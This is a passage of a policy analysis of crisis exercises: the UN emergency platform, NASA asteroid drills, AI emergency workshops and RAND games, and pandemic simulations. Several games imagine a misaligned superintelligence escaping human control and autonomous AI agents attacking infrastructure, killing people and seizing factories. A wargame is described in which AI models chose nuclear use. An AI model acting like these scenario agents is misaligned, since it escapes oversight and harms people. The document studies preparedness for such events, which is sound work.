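The platform was more practical. In the United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023), Guterres described it as a set of protocols for use in a crisis, without a permanent staff or institution. The Secretary-General would decide when to activate it, after consulting the president of the General Assembly, affected governments, relevant agencies and, where appropriate, the president of the Security Council. It would bring together governments, international banks, companies and scientists, who would make specific commitments and be accountable for them. Possible triggers included a pandemic, the accidental or deliberate release of a biological agent, a major cyberattack and an event in space. The list did not include AI, but the proposal also covered unforeseen risks.

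The platform would have helped with two of the six functions, because one official could have acted without waiting for a vote and companies would have taken part from the start. It would have done little for verification and nothing for enforcement, because Guterres promised full respect for states' sovereignty. It was also meant for responding to shocks after they happened, which may be too late for a threat that humanity has to prevent.

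Governments then negotiated the proposal as part of the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement for a UN summit in September 2024. *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* (Hoffman, 2024) traces the successive drafts, most of which weakened the Secretary-General's role.

| Version | What the Secretary-General would do |
|---|---|
| Guterres's proposal, March 2023 | Convene a platform under a standing authority |
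| First draft, January 2024 | Write protocols and convene a platform when a shock affects several regions |
| May 2024 | Convene platforms, and write the protocols in consultation with states |
| July 2024 | Develop protocols in consultation with states, respecting "national ownership and consent" |
| August 2024 | Present protocols for states to consider |
| Adopted text, September 2024 | Consider ways to strengthen the UN's response, within existing authorities |

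The adopted text on the United Nations' *Action 54(a)* page does not mention a platform. The definition of a global shock in the United Nations' *The Pact for the Future* (2024) also omits a reference to a "multistakeholder" response that was still there in August. Guterres's original 2021 idea included regular exercises to find and fill gaps, but these were already missing from the January, May and July drafts.

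Shortly before the summit, Hoffman expected governments to agree on some kind of coordination mechanism. He describes several objections. Some developing countries feared that the UN would recognise a shock as global only when it hurt rich states, and others wanted stronger protection for sovereignty. CIRSD (2024), a Belgrade think tank, also noted that states seemed suspicious of giving international institutions more authority in sensitive fields.

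Another objection was that the Secretary-General could already do all this. This has some merit, since Guterres set up a crisis group on food, energy and finance in April 2022 without any standing authority, and the General Assembly welcomed it the following month. Governments mainly gave up predictability. The next Secretary-General can still convene people, but nobody will know in advance when that will happen or who has to attend.

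On the day of the summit, Russia proposed amending even the weakened Pact to bar the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any State", as Global Policy UN Watch's *Down to the wire* (2024) recorded. The African Group moved to take no action on the amendment and won by 143 votes to 7. Delegates then adopted the Pact, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024). The majority could overcome Russia's objection because the Pact imposed almost nothing on anyone, but Russia would have been much harder to outvote on a rule that needed its compliance.

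A UN task team started work by April 2025 and prepared a short paper by June. Secretary-General Guterres's office planned to consult states later that year. Guterres also promised to finish standard procedures for global shocks by December 2025. It is unclear whether he did, and his term ends this month.

### The American asteroid exercises

Asteroid impact exercises are the best-documented case of governments practising for a possible global catastrophe. In 2013, after a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than a thousand people, the UN endorsed two new groups. The International Asteroid Warning Network links observatories and institutes that track asteroids. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group brings together space agencies to recommend missions, though it cannot order or pay for them.

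NASA and the US Federal Emergency Management Agency have run joint tabletop exercises on asteroids since 2013. SpaceNews reported that in the 2022 exercise, a small asteroid hit North Carolina six months after its discovery. All the players were American. In April 2024, the organisers invited foreign participants for the first time and gave players a much longer warning.

NASA's *Planetary Defense Interagency Tabletop Exercise 5 After-Action Report* (2024) describes how about 95 people spent two days on a single moment in an imagined asteroid crisis. The warning network had just announced a 72 per cent chance that an asteroid would hit Earth on 12 July 2038, a little over 14 years away. The asteroid was probably 100 to 320 metres wide, but could be anywhere from 60 to 800. The possible impact sites stretched from the South Pacific across North America, Spain and Portugal, and North Africa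 to Saudi Arabia. An impact could affect anywhere from zero to 20 million people, with an average of about 270,000. Telescopes would not be able to see the asteroid for seven months because it had moved too close to the Sun.

The players discussed three main options, which they then put to senior officials:

- **Wait** for new telescope observations in November 2024.
- **Fly past the asteroid.** The United States would immediately start building a probe, for about $200 million to $400 million, and encourage other countries to send their own.
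- **Travel alongside it.** A more capable spacecraft would cost $800 million to $1 billion. For another $200 million to $300 million, it could also try to push the asteroid off course.

Many participants wanted more information as soon as possible but doubted that anyone would pay for it while the danger was uncertain. One of them, quoted by Courthouse News, expected that "Congress will tell us to wait".

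The most important gap was the lack of a clear process for deciding what to do. Some players did not understand the planning group's role, and neither the United States nor other countries had worked out how to choose a mission. No international body existed to prepare people on the ground, and legal questions, including the use of nuclear explosives to deflect an asteroid, were unresolved. The organisers cut short the senior officials' discussion of the three options because time was running out, so the exercise did not show whether these officials could have reached a decision.

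In the feedback forms, 91 per cent of respondents said they felt better prepared. This figure measures their confidence, not how well they would perform.

### What the asteroid groups did about 2024 YR4

A real case came within a year, when a telescope in Chile discovered an asteroid on 27 December 2024. The asteroid, named 2024 YR4, was roughly 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city. By late January 2025, astronomers put the chance of an impact on 22 December 2032 at just over 1 per cent. The possible impact sites ran from the eastern Pacific through northern South America and Africa to South Asia.

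On 29 January, the warning network issued its first notification of a possible impact. It had agreed in advance to warn governments about any object wider than 10 metres with more than a 1 per cent chance of hitting Earth, so it did not need to hold a vote. The planning group's threshold for considering missions was 50 metres and the same probability. The group met in Vienna in early February, decided it was too early to recommend a mission, and planned to reconsider in the spring.

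The estimated chance of impact peaked at 3.1 per cent on 18 February. More observations then narrowed the range of possible orbits, and within a week the chance had fallen to a few in 100,000. A rise followed by a sudden fall is normal, because Earth takes up a larger share of the range as it shrinks, until the range no longer includes Earth. The asteroid still had about a 4 per cent chance of hitting the Moon until observations by the James Webb Space Telescope ruled that out in early 2026.

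The asteroid groups did well to warn governments promptly, use the same public data and not panic. The agreed thresholds are an especially good idea for other threats. Guterres had avoided fixed numbers for activating the emergency platform because he thought they could mislead, while some critics wanted fixed numbers so that politics would stay out of the decision. The asteroid case supports the critics, although nobody can calculate the risk from a new pathogen or AI system nearly as precisely as the risk from an asteroid.

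But the hardest functions were never tested, because the danger disappeared before anyone had to pay for a mission. If the danger had remained, the asteroid would have been out of view from spring 2025 until mid-2028. NASA usually takes three years to develop a fly-by mission and five to develop a spacecraft that travels alongside an asteroid. If governments had waited until 2028 to start, the fly-by could have launched about a year and a half before the impact date, but the other spacecraft would not have been ready in time.

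### Why asteroids are an easier test

No government gains by hiding an asteroid, and astronomers in many countries can check its orbit for themselves, so governments have little reason to argue about the cause of the threat. Verification and enforcement hardly matter, because one capable state can act for everyone. In 2022, without needing China's permission or Russia's money, NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour.

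Some cooperation would still be important. If a spacecraft pushed an asteroid too weakly, it could move the impact from one country to another, and the second country would want a say beforehand. Other governments might also object to an American nuclear explosion in space, even one intended to save them.

Good results in asteroid scenarios are weak evidence that institutions could cope with an engineered pandemic or misaligned AI, but bad results are more informative. If governments have no agreed way to choose a mission with 14 years' warning and no opponent, they are unlikely to do better with three weeks' warning and a rival that denies the threat.

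### Absent rivals and scripted cooperation

The people whose cooperation is most doubtful are often missing from exercises. *Tabletop Exercise Illuminates Gaps in Responding to Theoretical Asteroid Threats* (2024) lists the European Space Agency and the agencies of Canada, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom as foreign participants in the 2024 exercise. China's and Russia's agencies are not listed, although both belong to the planning group. According to the slides for NASA's *Module 3* (2024), even the international network's warning came from a NASA official, who was the network's coordinating officer. An exercise among allies can reveal missing procedures but not whether rivals would trust the data. Having Americans play the Chinese delegation is only a partial substitute, because they may act out what Americans already believe about China.

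Players also cannot commit their governments. An official who agrees in an exercise to share a pathogen sample or pay for a spacecraft gives up nothing, while a real minister would have to face a parliament, voters and angry companies. Exercises therefore probably overstate how much governments would cooperate. They can occasionally understate it, if officials stick to their public positions for fear of seeming to make a concession.

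Organisers can also build cooperation into a scenario. NASA told players beforehand that facilitators would guide them towards a consensus on what to recommend. During the exercise, a UN official said that the UN could convene an emergency platform for a major event in space. Governments had not agreed to such a platform, and five months later they left it out of the Pact.

The problem is more serious in written scenarios, where nobody can object. In *Three worlds in 2035*, Engelke, Lindsay and Saffo imagine that a doomsday cult uses AI to make a deadlier form of smallpox in 2029 and that police and intelligence services stop it at the last minute. Alarmed, the United States, China and Russia help to create an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with technology companies and scientific organisations as members. The body gets its funding quickly. This is a plausible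 response to a near miss, but they do not explain how the three rivals agreed on inspections or what happens if one refuses entry, which are the parts that most need testing.

Organisers could make exercises harder at little extra cost. They could give each team private instructions, including reasons to cheat, and allow it to walk out. They could also run the same crisis twice, once with a cooperative rival and once with a rival that hides evidence, and compare how long each group takes to reach a decision. In at least one round, a team should be free to refuse the final agreement, so that the others have to decide how to respond.

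## Exercises on misaligned and uncontrolled AI

Exercises about dangerous AI seldom include a rival team that could hide evidence or refuse an agreement. Organisers usually invite officials and experts from one country or a group of allies, describe a crisis, and ask what their government should do. This is a good way to learn what officials think they lack. Two of the best-documented examples are a workshop in Ottawa and a long series of games at RAND.

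### The Ottawa workshop

On 26 March 2025, about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives, spent a day in Ottawa discussing what advanced AI could mean for national security. CIGI and Canada's Privy Council Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and Cabinet, hosted the workshop. Duncan Cass-Beggs, the former head of strategic foresight at the OECD, and Matthew da Mota wrote CIGI's report on it.

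The participants received a background paper in advance, which described the future of AI using three variables:

- **Capability.** By 2030, AI could stall, reach a plateau, keep improving fast, reach AGI, or reach superintelligence, meaning that it vastly exceeds humans at most or all mental work.
- **Controllability.** People either can or cannot reliably make AI systems do what they intend.
- **Number of actors.** The most advanced AI could belong to many developers, two close rivals or a single leader.

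This gives 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations, of which the workshop considered five. The choice favoured extreme scenarios because governments tend to neglect them. (ASI, in the name of the last one, stands for artificial superintelligence.)

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Can people control it? | Who has it? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Slightly better than in 2026 | Mostly | Many companies in many countries | Criminals and terrorists misuse it |
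| Precarious Precipice | Better than people at many tasks, but short of AGI | Mostly | Many companies and states | Societies rely on it too much, or it suddenly improves |
| Hypercompetition | Superintelligence | Yes | Two or more rivals | War |
| Hyperpower | Superintelligence | Yes | One company or government | Global tyranny |
| Rogue ASI | Superintelligence | No | Nobody | Human extinction |

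In the Precarious Precipice scenario, AI agents in 2030 can complete coding and engineering tasks that take human experts several hours or days. Leading systems can already complete software tasks of that length.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota think it very unlikely that people could control a superintelligence by 2030. They included two scenarios in which people do control one, because some companies and policymakers are aiming for that result and even success would bring serious dangers.

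The selection leaves out uncontrollable AI weaker than superintelligence, on the grounds that weaker systems should be easier to control and that AGI would probably lead to superintelligence almost at once. But a misaligned system about as capable as human experts could do great harm and still be possible to stop, so practising an emergency response would be most useful for that case. In Rogue ASI, it is probably too late to stop the system once it can outthink humanity, and the story ends with human extinction. Britain's Take-Off scenario stops earlier and leaves officials more to decide.

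### What the participants disagreed about

The workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The report's appendix therefore summarises the discussions without naming anyone, so readers cannot tell whether a remark came from an intelligence officer or someone from an AI company.

In one of two discussions of Hyperpower, participants considered a world where only the United States has a controllable superintelligence. Some thought it might solve almost every problem, while others replied that many global problems persist for lack of political will, which a superintelligence would not supply. Several thought nuclear war was the main danger, perhaps because an adversary would attack before the gap in power grew too wide. Participants also considered that the country in control might pretend to destroy its superintelligence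 under an agreement, then keep using it in secret.

In the other version, only China has the superintelligence. Participants identified no benefits, and some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". Several trusted the United States more because it was Canada's ally. When asked what would happen if American politics changed that, some suggested Canada could only hope to stay on America's good side.

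The technology was the same in both versions, so the difference came mostly from opinions about its owner. Those opinions may be reasonable, but they would make a worldwide ban harder to negotiate, because a ban has to bind friendly developers as strictly as hostile ones, and officials who fear only the hostile ones may not insist on that.

Participants also disagreed about whether a shared danger would bring rivals together. In the Rogue ASI discussion, some argued that everyone could be motivated to avoid humanity's destruction. They wanted international agreements with monitoring that would keep working during a conflict. But one participant in the closing session said that "mutual disarmament will not happen" and compared the situation to nuclear deterrence, which depends on rivals talking to each other.

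Another disagreement was about how many people should control the most powerful systems. A participant observed that the riskiest scenarios were those with superintelligence in the fewest hands, and the appendix particularly emphasizes distributed control. Distributing control would make tyranny less likely, but it would also allow more actors to start a catastrophe through carelessness or malice.

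Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest a way around this in a footnote. An international body that includes rival military powers could control the most powerful AI. Each power could threaten to retaliate if another tried to seize the system, so there would be few systems and no single power would control them. In principle, this addresses both dangers. But the rivals would have to trust each other enough to create the body, and nobody could be sure that a member had not kept a second system at home.

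Participants agreed more on practical preparations. They wanted international monitoring of AI capabilities, protection for whistleblowers, and measurable warning signs with agreed responses. The warning signs would resemble the asteroid network's thresholds, although participants did not settle what to measure.

### A ban on "any actor globally"

The report's recommendations go further than most of the discussion. Its executive summary calls for preventing the development of AGI or superintelligence "by any actor globally" until a legitimate and qualified process finds the risk tolerable. Scientists would estimate a proposed system's risks and benefits, and a political process, ideally involving citizens, would decide how much risk to accept.

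This ban would require near-flawless collaboration, because a single developer that ignored it, wherever it was based, could be enough to defeat it. Yet the same summary says that avoiding the worst risks will probably require cooperation among all governments with jurisdiction over the most advanced AI companies, which could be only a few governments. Both statements can hold while few companies can build such systems, but as the technology spreads, cooperation among those governments is no longer enough.

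The report is also inconsistent about how soon a ban should start. The executive summary recommends preventing these systems now, subject to later approval. A more detailed list recommends developing the ability to prevent superintelligence "if necessary" and preparing an agreement that could enforce a moratorium "if required". A government could accept the second version without yet deciding whether to impose a ban.

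The workshop does not show that Canadian security officials want a worldwide ban. The executive summary lists the ban among the recommendations participants raised, but the appendix contains only weaker support for it. The Rogue ASI group considered international agreements the most important way to avoid that outcome, and the priorities listed for the closing session include monitoring, incident reporting and adaptable laws, but not a ban. CIGI invited participants to comment on a draft but warns that the final text may not represent all of their views.

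Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that governments should prepare even if AGI or superintelligence has only a 5 per cent chance of arriving within five years, because the consequences would be so large. That is a strong argument for having a plan, but a weaker one for carrying out every part of it at once. They divide their proposals into "no regrets" measures, which would help in most scenarios, and "necessary bets", which would matter mainly in one. They suggest that governments may need to pursue both, and consider the cost modest compared with the stakes. This is plausible for monitoring and emergency planning, but a ban on AGI could mean a much larger sacrifice, since it would also delay the medical and economic benefits the report expects from advanced AI.

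They deliberately did not limit themselves to what is politically feasible today. They argue that what is feasible can change suddenly, as it did in the 2008 financial crisis and during Covid-19.

#### What could start without Washington and Beijing

CIGI's report recommends that, if the leading AI powers are unwilling to cooperate, other governments build the foundations of agreements those powers could join later. Several of the "no regrets" measures would suit these governments. Canada and European countries could do joint research on AI safety, share information about incidents, and agree in advance how to respond to an emergency. They could also work with officials from rival powers towards a shared understanding of the risks.

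None of this would stop an American or Chinese company, but it could save time if a serious accident changed minds in Washington and Beijing. Negotiators would already have a draft text and tested ways of exchanging information, so they could start with the hardest questions, such as who may inspect a data centre.

### RAND's Day After AGI games

RAND's exercises are shorter and more numerous. In about a year, its staff ran 52 games using nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, according to RAND's Rich Girven. Each game lasts two hours, so the average was about 13 players per game. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page now puts the number of games in the hundreds.

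RAND designed the games on the assumption that AGI policy will probably develop through a series of crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain for governments to manage it mainly through laws passed in advance. The games are meant to reveal what officials would wish they had prepared.

In many games, the players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a group of cabinet members and other senior officials who advise the President. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The crisis is usually set 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world otherwise much like the present. Players discuss the crisis and recommend a response. They then receive an update, which usually makes things worse, and discuss it again. They don't have to prepare. Notetakers record the judgements players struggled with, the capabilities they wanted, and the ready-made plans ("playbooks")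 they thought the government should write.

The short format lets RAND repeat a scenario with many different groups. But two hours leaves little time to negotiate a text or discover that another ministry has blocked it, and both often delay international action.

#### Confront China or work with it?

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, the game closest to the case missing from the Ottawa workshop. The game begins with a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried it out. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking control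 of factories.

RAND ran the game four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In every game, players' plans for the first turn depended on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad coalition, preferably including China |
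| Rogue AI agents | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks |

Players thought they could not do all of this at once, because mobilising against China would rule out working closely with it. They therefore wanted the government to be able to identify the source of an AI-enabled attack much faster. Until then, they favoured measures that would be useful no matter who was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. Players who feared further attacks leaned towards more aggressive action.

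Better evidence would not settle the matter by itself, because the choice also depends on how harmful each mistake would be. Suppose officials think there is a probability *q* that China was responsible. Let *G* be the harm from cooperating with a guilty China and *I* the harm from confronting an innocent one. Cooperation is better if *qG* is less than (1 − *q*)*I*, or equivalently if *q* is below *I*/(*G* + *I*). If confronting an innocent China would be four times as harmful as cooperating with a guilty one, officials should cooperate unless they are more than 80 per cent sure of its guilt. If it would be only a quarter as harmful, they should confront China once they are more than 20 per cent sure. Two advisers who agree on every fact about China's responsibility could therefore recommend opposite policies if they weigh these harms differently.

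After AI agents were blamed in the second turn, players in all four games considered international cooperation vital, including with China. They wanted the United States to open a back channel to Beijing about rogue AI before any such crisis, so that both governments would already be familiar with the threat. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the emergency. One group noted that the AI agents would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications, so a back channel would need equipment that still worked and that both governments trusted.

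The agreement about China is less impressive because the organisers had told the players who was responsible for the crisis. A real president would have to convince Chinese leaders, perhaps with intelligence that American agencies did not want to reveal. Those leaders might suspect that the AI agents were an American weapon. The game shows that Americans may want China's help in such a crisis, but no player had to decide whether China would give it.

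Two groups also discussed how much to tell the public but could not agree on what civilians should do. Some players thought people might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others feared that this would damage equipment needed for the response and make the crisis worse. The players agreed that the government needed a communication plan, whatever role it chose for the public.

#### Two Moonshots

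*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the other early game, which is about a race to AGI. The game begins when American intelligence learns that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has reached AGI and asks the US government for direct support.

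Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to slow its progress or speed up America's. Their proposals included relaxing energy rules and giving companies access to classified data. Players who worried more about the threat to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

This disagreement is a problem for models that treat each country as a single decision-maker. In RAND's two-country model of the race, restraint is stable if the shared danger outweighs the gain from accelerating and each side trusts the other to hold back. In Two Moonshots, people advising the same president could not agree on the danger or on how long the winner's advantage would last. To predict American behaviour, the Chinese government would have to guess which group of advisers would win the argument, and American officials would face the same difficulty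 with China.

The players also wanted a way to check China's and the company's claims, which would be useful because a false claim can start a race as easily as a true one. Players who believed that being first would bring a lasting advantage wanted to act so quickly that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures, which usually give a foreign ministry or a safety agency a chance to object.

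Later games did not resolve the dilemma. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 games from April 2025 to May 2026. Players thought that adopting AI faster to keep up with China could worsen unrest at home, while slowing down could reduce the United States' economic and political power.

#### The synthesis on loss of control

In 2026, RAND published a synthesis of 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026. They concern a period when governments might lose technical control of AI along with economic stability and public legitimacy. Two of the five scenarios are about energy, in Europe and on the Korean Peninsula, and the other three are called Remote Control, Cyber Surprise, and Business and Civil Society. Loss of control here covers more than a single misaligned system escaping human oversight, so the 26 games shouldn't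 all be counted as rehearsals of Rogue ASI.

A separate RAND report on what Europe would need in order to prepare for harmful effects of AI covers 17 games played in Europe or with European scenarios between October 2025 and February 2026. The synthesis includes a European scenario and shares Business and Civil Society with the study of economic effects, so adding up the reports' totals would probably count some games twice.

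Both reports collect the issues players raised, the capabilities they wanted and the plans they thought necessary. A request that recurs across countries and scenarios is more persuasive than one made in a single game. Meeting it could still be a poor use of money, since players don't have to fit their requests within a budget.

### Allies and secrets

The most relevant recent exercises for governments took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe, Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, designed them. At each one, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in an AI emergency (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). The emergency involved criminals misusing AI rather than a loss of control, but it required many of the decisions that a loss of control would.

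In the first turn, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional government-funded AI model, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. In the second, another developer releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. The government could pressure FlowGPT's developer, but it has no such leverage over a model that anyone can download. Near-flawless collaboration becomes much harder because the problem now involves potentially thousands of users instead of one company.

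Officials debated whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with a small group of trusted allies or more widely, including with possible adversaries. Wider sharing could help more countries protect themselves, but it could also reveal how a government detects attacks and which of its systems are vulnerable. The officials wanted international arrangements that could start working quickly, because they found negotiating during the crisis too slow.

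Disclosure was difficult even before allies were involved. The officials had no independent way to evaluate FlowGPT and relied on what its developer chose to tell them. Acting against the company also meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product, which would give a real cabinet a strong reason to delay warning other countries. The officials also lost time arguing about whether they faced a national crisis, and wanted to agree on thresholds beforehand.

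When warning the public, the officials preferred giving specific, practical advice to the people and organisations most at risk over issuing general alarms or staying silent. Axios reported in October 2026 that AI companies now also rehearse for a catastrophic incident.

American players had similar trouble with allies. In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, based on seven games up to April 2026, China exploits public anger about AI and job losses, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to decide in time who was behind the events. They thought the United States and its allies would do better to identify the attacker and respond together, but the means of doing so were underdeveloped. If allies cannot quickly agree on who attacked them, it will be even harder to persuade a suspicious rival that an AI system was responsible.

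### Nobody from Beijing

The descriptions of these exercises mention no Chinese officials among the players. RAND's economic series came closest, with players from the United States, Europe and Asia. The officials in the Ottawa and European exercises came from countries allied with the United States.

Two other RAND games deal more directly with how states treat and react to each other. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) covers Breakwater, a game that examines when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other's AI programmes. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game about national leaders' decisions as AGI arrives and changes their economies and armed forces.

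In Intelligence Rising, another long-running game, players act as governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. It concludes that AI races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial to reducing catastrophic risks. That is a large number of games for this field, but the rules partly determine how dangerous racing is, so the games cannot independently establish that racing is dangerous in reality.

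An exercise with real Chinese participants could show what none of these games can, such as what evidence about a rogue system Chinese experts would accept and whom they would call first. They probably wouldn't speak freely about their government's plans, but even a refusal to answer would show organisers where an agreement might fail.

### How much weight the games can bear

The results of these exercises are mostly opinions. Players in Robot Insurgency call for a back channel to Beijing, which is evidence that informed people consider it useful. But no group played the same crisis with a back channel and compared the results, so the exercise does not show whether one would prevent a catastrophe.

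The choice of players also affects what the games can show. Current or former government officials filled only 17 of the 50 player places in the four Robot Insurgency games, and 11 of those 17 were in the fourth game. In the third, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts. Smith and colleagues wanted a wide range of backgrounds because the effects of AGI are so uncertain. That is reasonable for collecting ideas, but the decisions of a junior analyst playing the Secretary of Defense are weak evidence of how a real one would behave.

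Organisers also shape participants' choices through the story. China is an early suspect in Robot Insurgency, a competitor in Two Moonshots and the attacker in Societal Warfare. None of the three begins with China reporting its own accident or proposing a joint halt, though American officials might find either much harder to handle than another hostile act. In Ottawa, the choice of scenarios led participants to spend most of the day on superintelligence.

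Small changes to a game can greatly affect its outcome. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes an experiment in which AI models played two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The models avoided war in the first two versions, even when one side received extra weapons. In the third, the organisers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons. The organisers ran each version only a few times, and people may react differently from AI models. But the article says that small numbers of runs and uncontrolled variables are normal in wargaming, so games with human players can have the same problem.

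The hosts and funders often have their own views on the subject. Cass-Beggs, whose report recommends international cooperation, runs an initiative to promote international governance of AI and had already proposed a treaty. Stephen Clare, who co-wrote the treaty proposal, also co-wrote the report on the European exercises. Donors to the Robot Insurgency research included Open Philanthropy, Longview and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, all of whom have long supported work on catastrophic risks from AI. Open Philanthropy and Longview also supported the OECD's work on the subject. Similar recommendations from these projects are therefore not fully independent.

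RAND replies that donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations, and it puts its research reports through peer review. There is no evidence that any funder altered a result. Funders can still affect which questions researchers study, and people who already fear rogue AI are more interested in scenarios about it. The gaps that players found would still be real even if funders had influenced the choice of scenario.

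Girven says the aim is preparedness, not prediction, and CIGI presents its report as a starting point for discussion. This is a good answer to the complaint that the scenarios are unlikely. If players discover that nobody knows how to shut down a compromised network, that gap exists whether or not rogue AI ever appears. The answer is weaker when a report recommends expensive or intrusive measures, because governments then need some idea of how likely the danger is and whether the measures would work.

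As a partial remedy, Smith and colleagues at RAND plan to run Robot Insurgency again with some of the missing capabilities in place, such as rapid identification of the attacker, and to give players ready-made plans to criticise. Comparing those games with the first four could show whether faster identification changes players' choices. The test would be better still if one team played China and did not believe the evidence.

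## Exercises on engineered and fast-spreading pandemics

Organisers of pandemic exercises have had more success getting officials from rival countries to take part together. George Gao, then head of the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention, joined American officials in two exercises, one in New York in 2019 and one online in 2021.

The stories usually begin after a virus has started to spread, which makes them less demanding than Vulnerable World. Preventing anyone from releasing an engineered pathogen may require near-flawless collaboration, but once an outbreak has begun, even imperfect cooperation can save many lives. The exercises mainly test whether governments would report an outbreak, agree on its cause and act in time. (National exercises, such as Britain's Cygnus and Pegasus or America's Dark Winter and Crimson Contagion, mostly test one country's plans.)

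### Health ministers in Anycountry

The earliest of these international exercises had the most senior participants. In May 2017, the German government hosted the first meeting of health ministers from the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and Russia. The programme included a four-hour tabletop exercise with the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank, according to Medical Xpress' *Top health officials to simulate disease outbreak response* (2017).

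In the scenario, a deadly respiratory virus breaks out in Anycountry, a fictional low-income state, and spreads to its neighbours. Anycountry depends on tourism and is reluctant to report the outbreak or admit a WHO assessment team. Margaret Chan, then head of WHO, told the G20 health ministers that these details looked "deeply familiar" (WHO's *Keynote speech at the G20 Health Ministers’ Meeting*).

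The ministers had to consider how to get early reports from a country with reasons to withhold them, and how to support WHO. The questions in the G20 outline (2017) also covered whether travel and trade restrictions would help, and how to avoid unjustified ones. Germany later published the materials so that others could run the exercise, but there seems to be no public record of what the ministers decided.

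The G20 ministers passed a seven-page declaration on pandemic preparedness and drug-resistant infections (IP-Watch, 2017). Diplomats had probably negotiated most of it beforehand. Some outside experts welcomed the meeting but worried that it framed global health as a security problem for rich countries. The exercise gives this complaint some support, because the ministers discussed how to help a poor country with a weak health system and did not have to consider an outbreak that started in a G20 country.

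### Event 201 and the claim of foreknowledge

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation ran Event 201 in New York on 18 October 2019. Its 15 players came from companies, governments and public health bodies. In the scenario, a new coronavirus passes from pigs to people in Brazil and spreads around the world. It kills 65 million people in 18 months, and no vaccine is available in the first year.

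The players acted as an emergency board advising governments, international bodies and companies. They discussed who should get a scarce antiviral drug, whether to keep travel and trade going, and how to deal with false information. The organisers published seven recommendations in January 2020, when the real pandemic had already begun. These included larger international stockpiles of medical supplies and continued travel and trade during a severe pandemic.

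This timing led some people to claim, falsely, that the organisers had known about Covid-19 in advance. SARS and MERS had already caused deadly outbreaks, which was reason enough to choose a coronavirus. The fictional virus also started on another continent and killed far more people than Covid-19 did, even by the higher estimates of Covid-19 deaths. Organisers choose from a fairly short list of diseases that worry specialists, so a real outbreak will sometimes resemble one of their scenarios.

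In a 2021 exercise, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, imagined an attack with monkeypox in May 2022. A real and much milder monkeypox outbreak spread internationally that same month, and NTI added a note about it to its announcement of the exercise.

Johns Hopkins had to explain publicly in January 2020 that its pandemic exercise Event 201 was not a prediction. When it ran another pandemic exercise in October 2022, Western Standard, a Canadian news site, opened its report by noting that the date was close to the anniversary of Event 201. Organisers could avoid such trouble by choosing less plausible diseases or publishing less, but either would make their exercises less useful.

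### Five exercises in Munich

NTI has run five exercises with the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders. Each had roughly 14 to 22 players. The 2021 players included Gao, WHO's head of emergencies, the UN's disarmament chief and an official from the US National Security Council. The latest exercise, in February 2025, included two experts from organisations in Beijing but no Chinese officials. NTI does not seem to have run a sixth at the 2026 conference.

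The second exercise took place in February 2020, just after the WHO declared Covid-19 an international emergency. According to Yassif's *Preventing Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, players discussed the risks from new biotechnology and how to deter states from developing biological weapons. The other four exercises were all about attacks.

| Year | Story | Who did it, and when players find out | Main question for international bodies |
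|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Drug-resistant plague spreads from Vestia and kills about 80% of patients | Terrorists, perhaps with a state sponsor; in the last phase | Who coordinates the response, and who investigates? |
| 2021 | Monkeypox spreads from Brinia and kills 271 million people | Terrorists who infiltrated a civilian laboratory; almost a year after the attack | When should WHO warn the world? |
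| 2022 | A cattle virus from Andoriban infects people and kills 120 million | A hostile state, Manria, which uses cyberattacks to hide its role; after a long period of confusion | Who can establish where an outbreak came from? |
| 2025 | A virus spreads from Ankovia and kills 60 million people | Extremists who used AI tools; four weeks after the first move | How can governments prevent another attack? |

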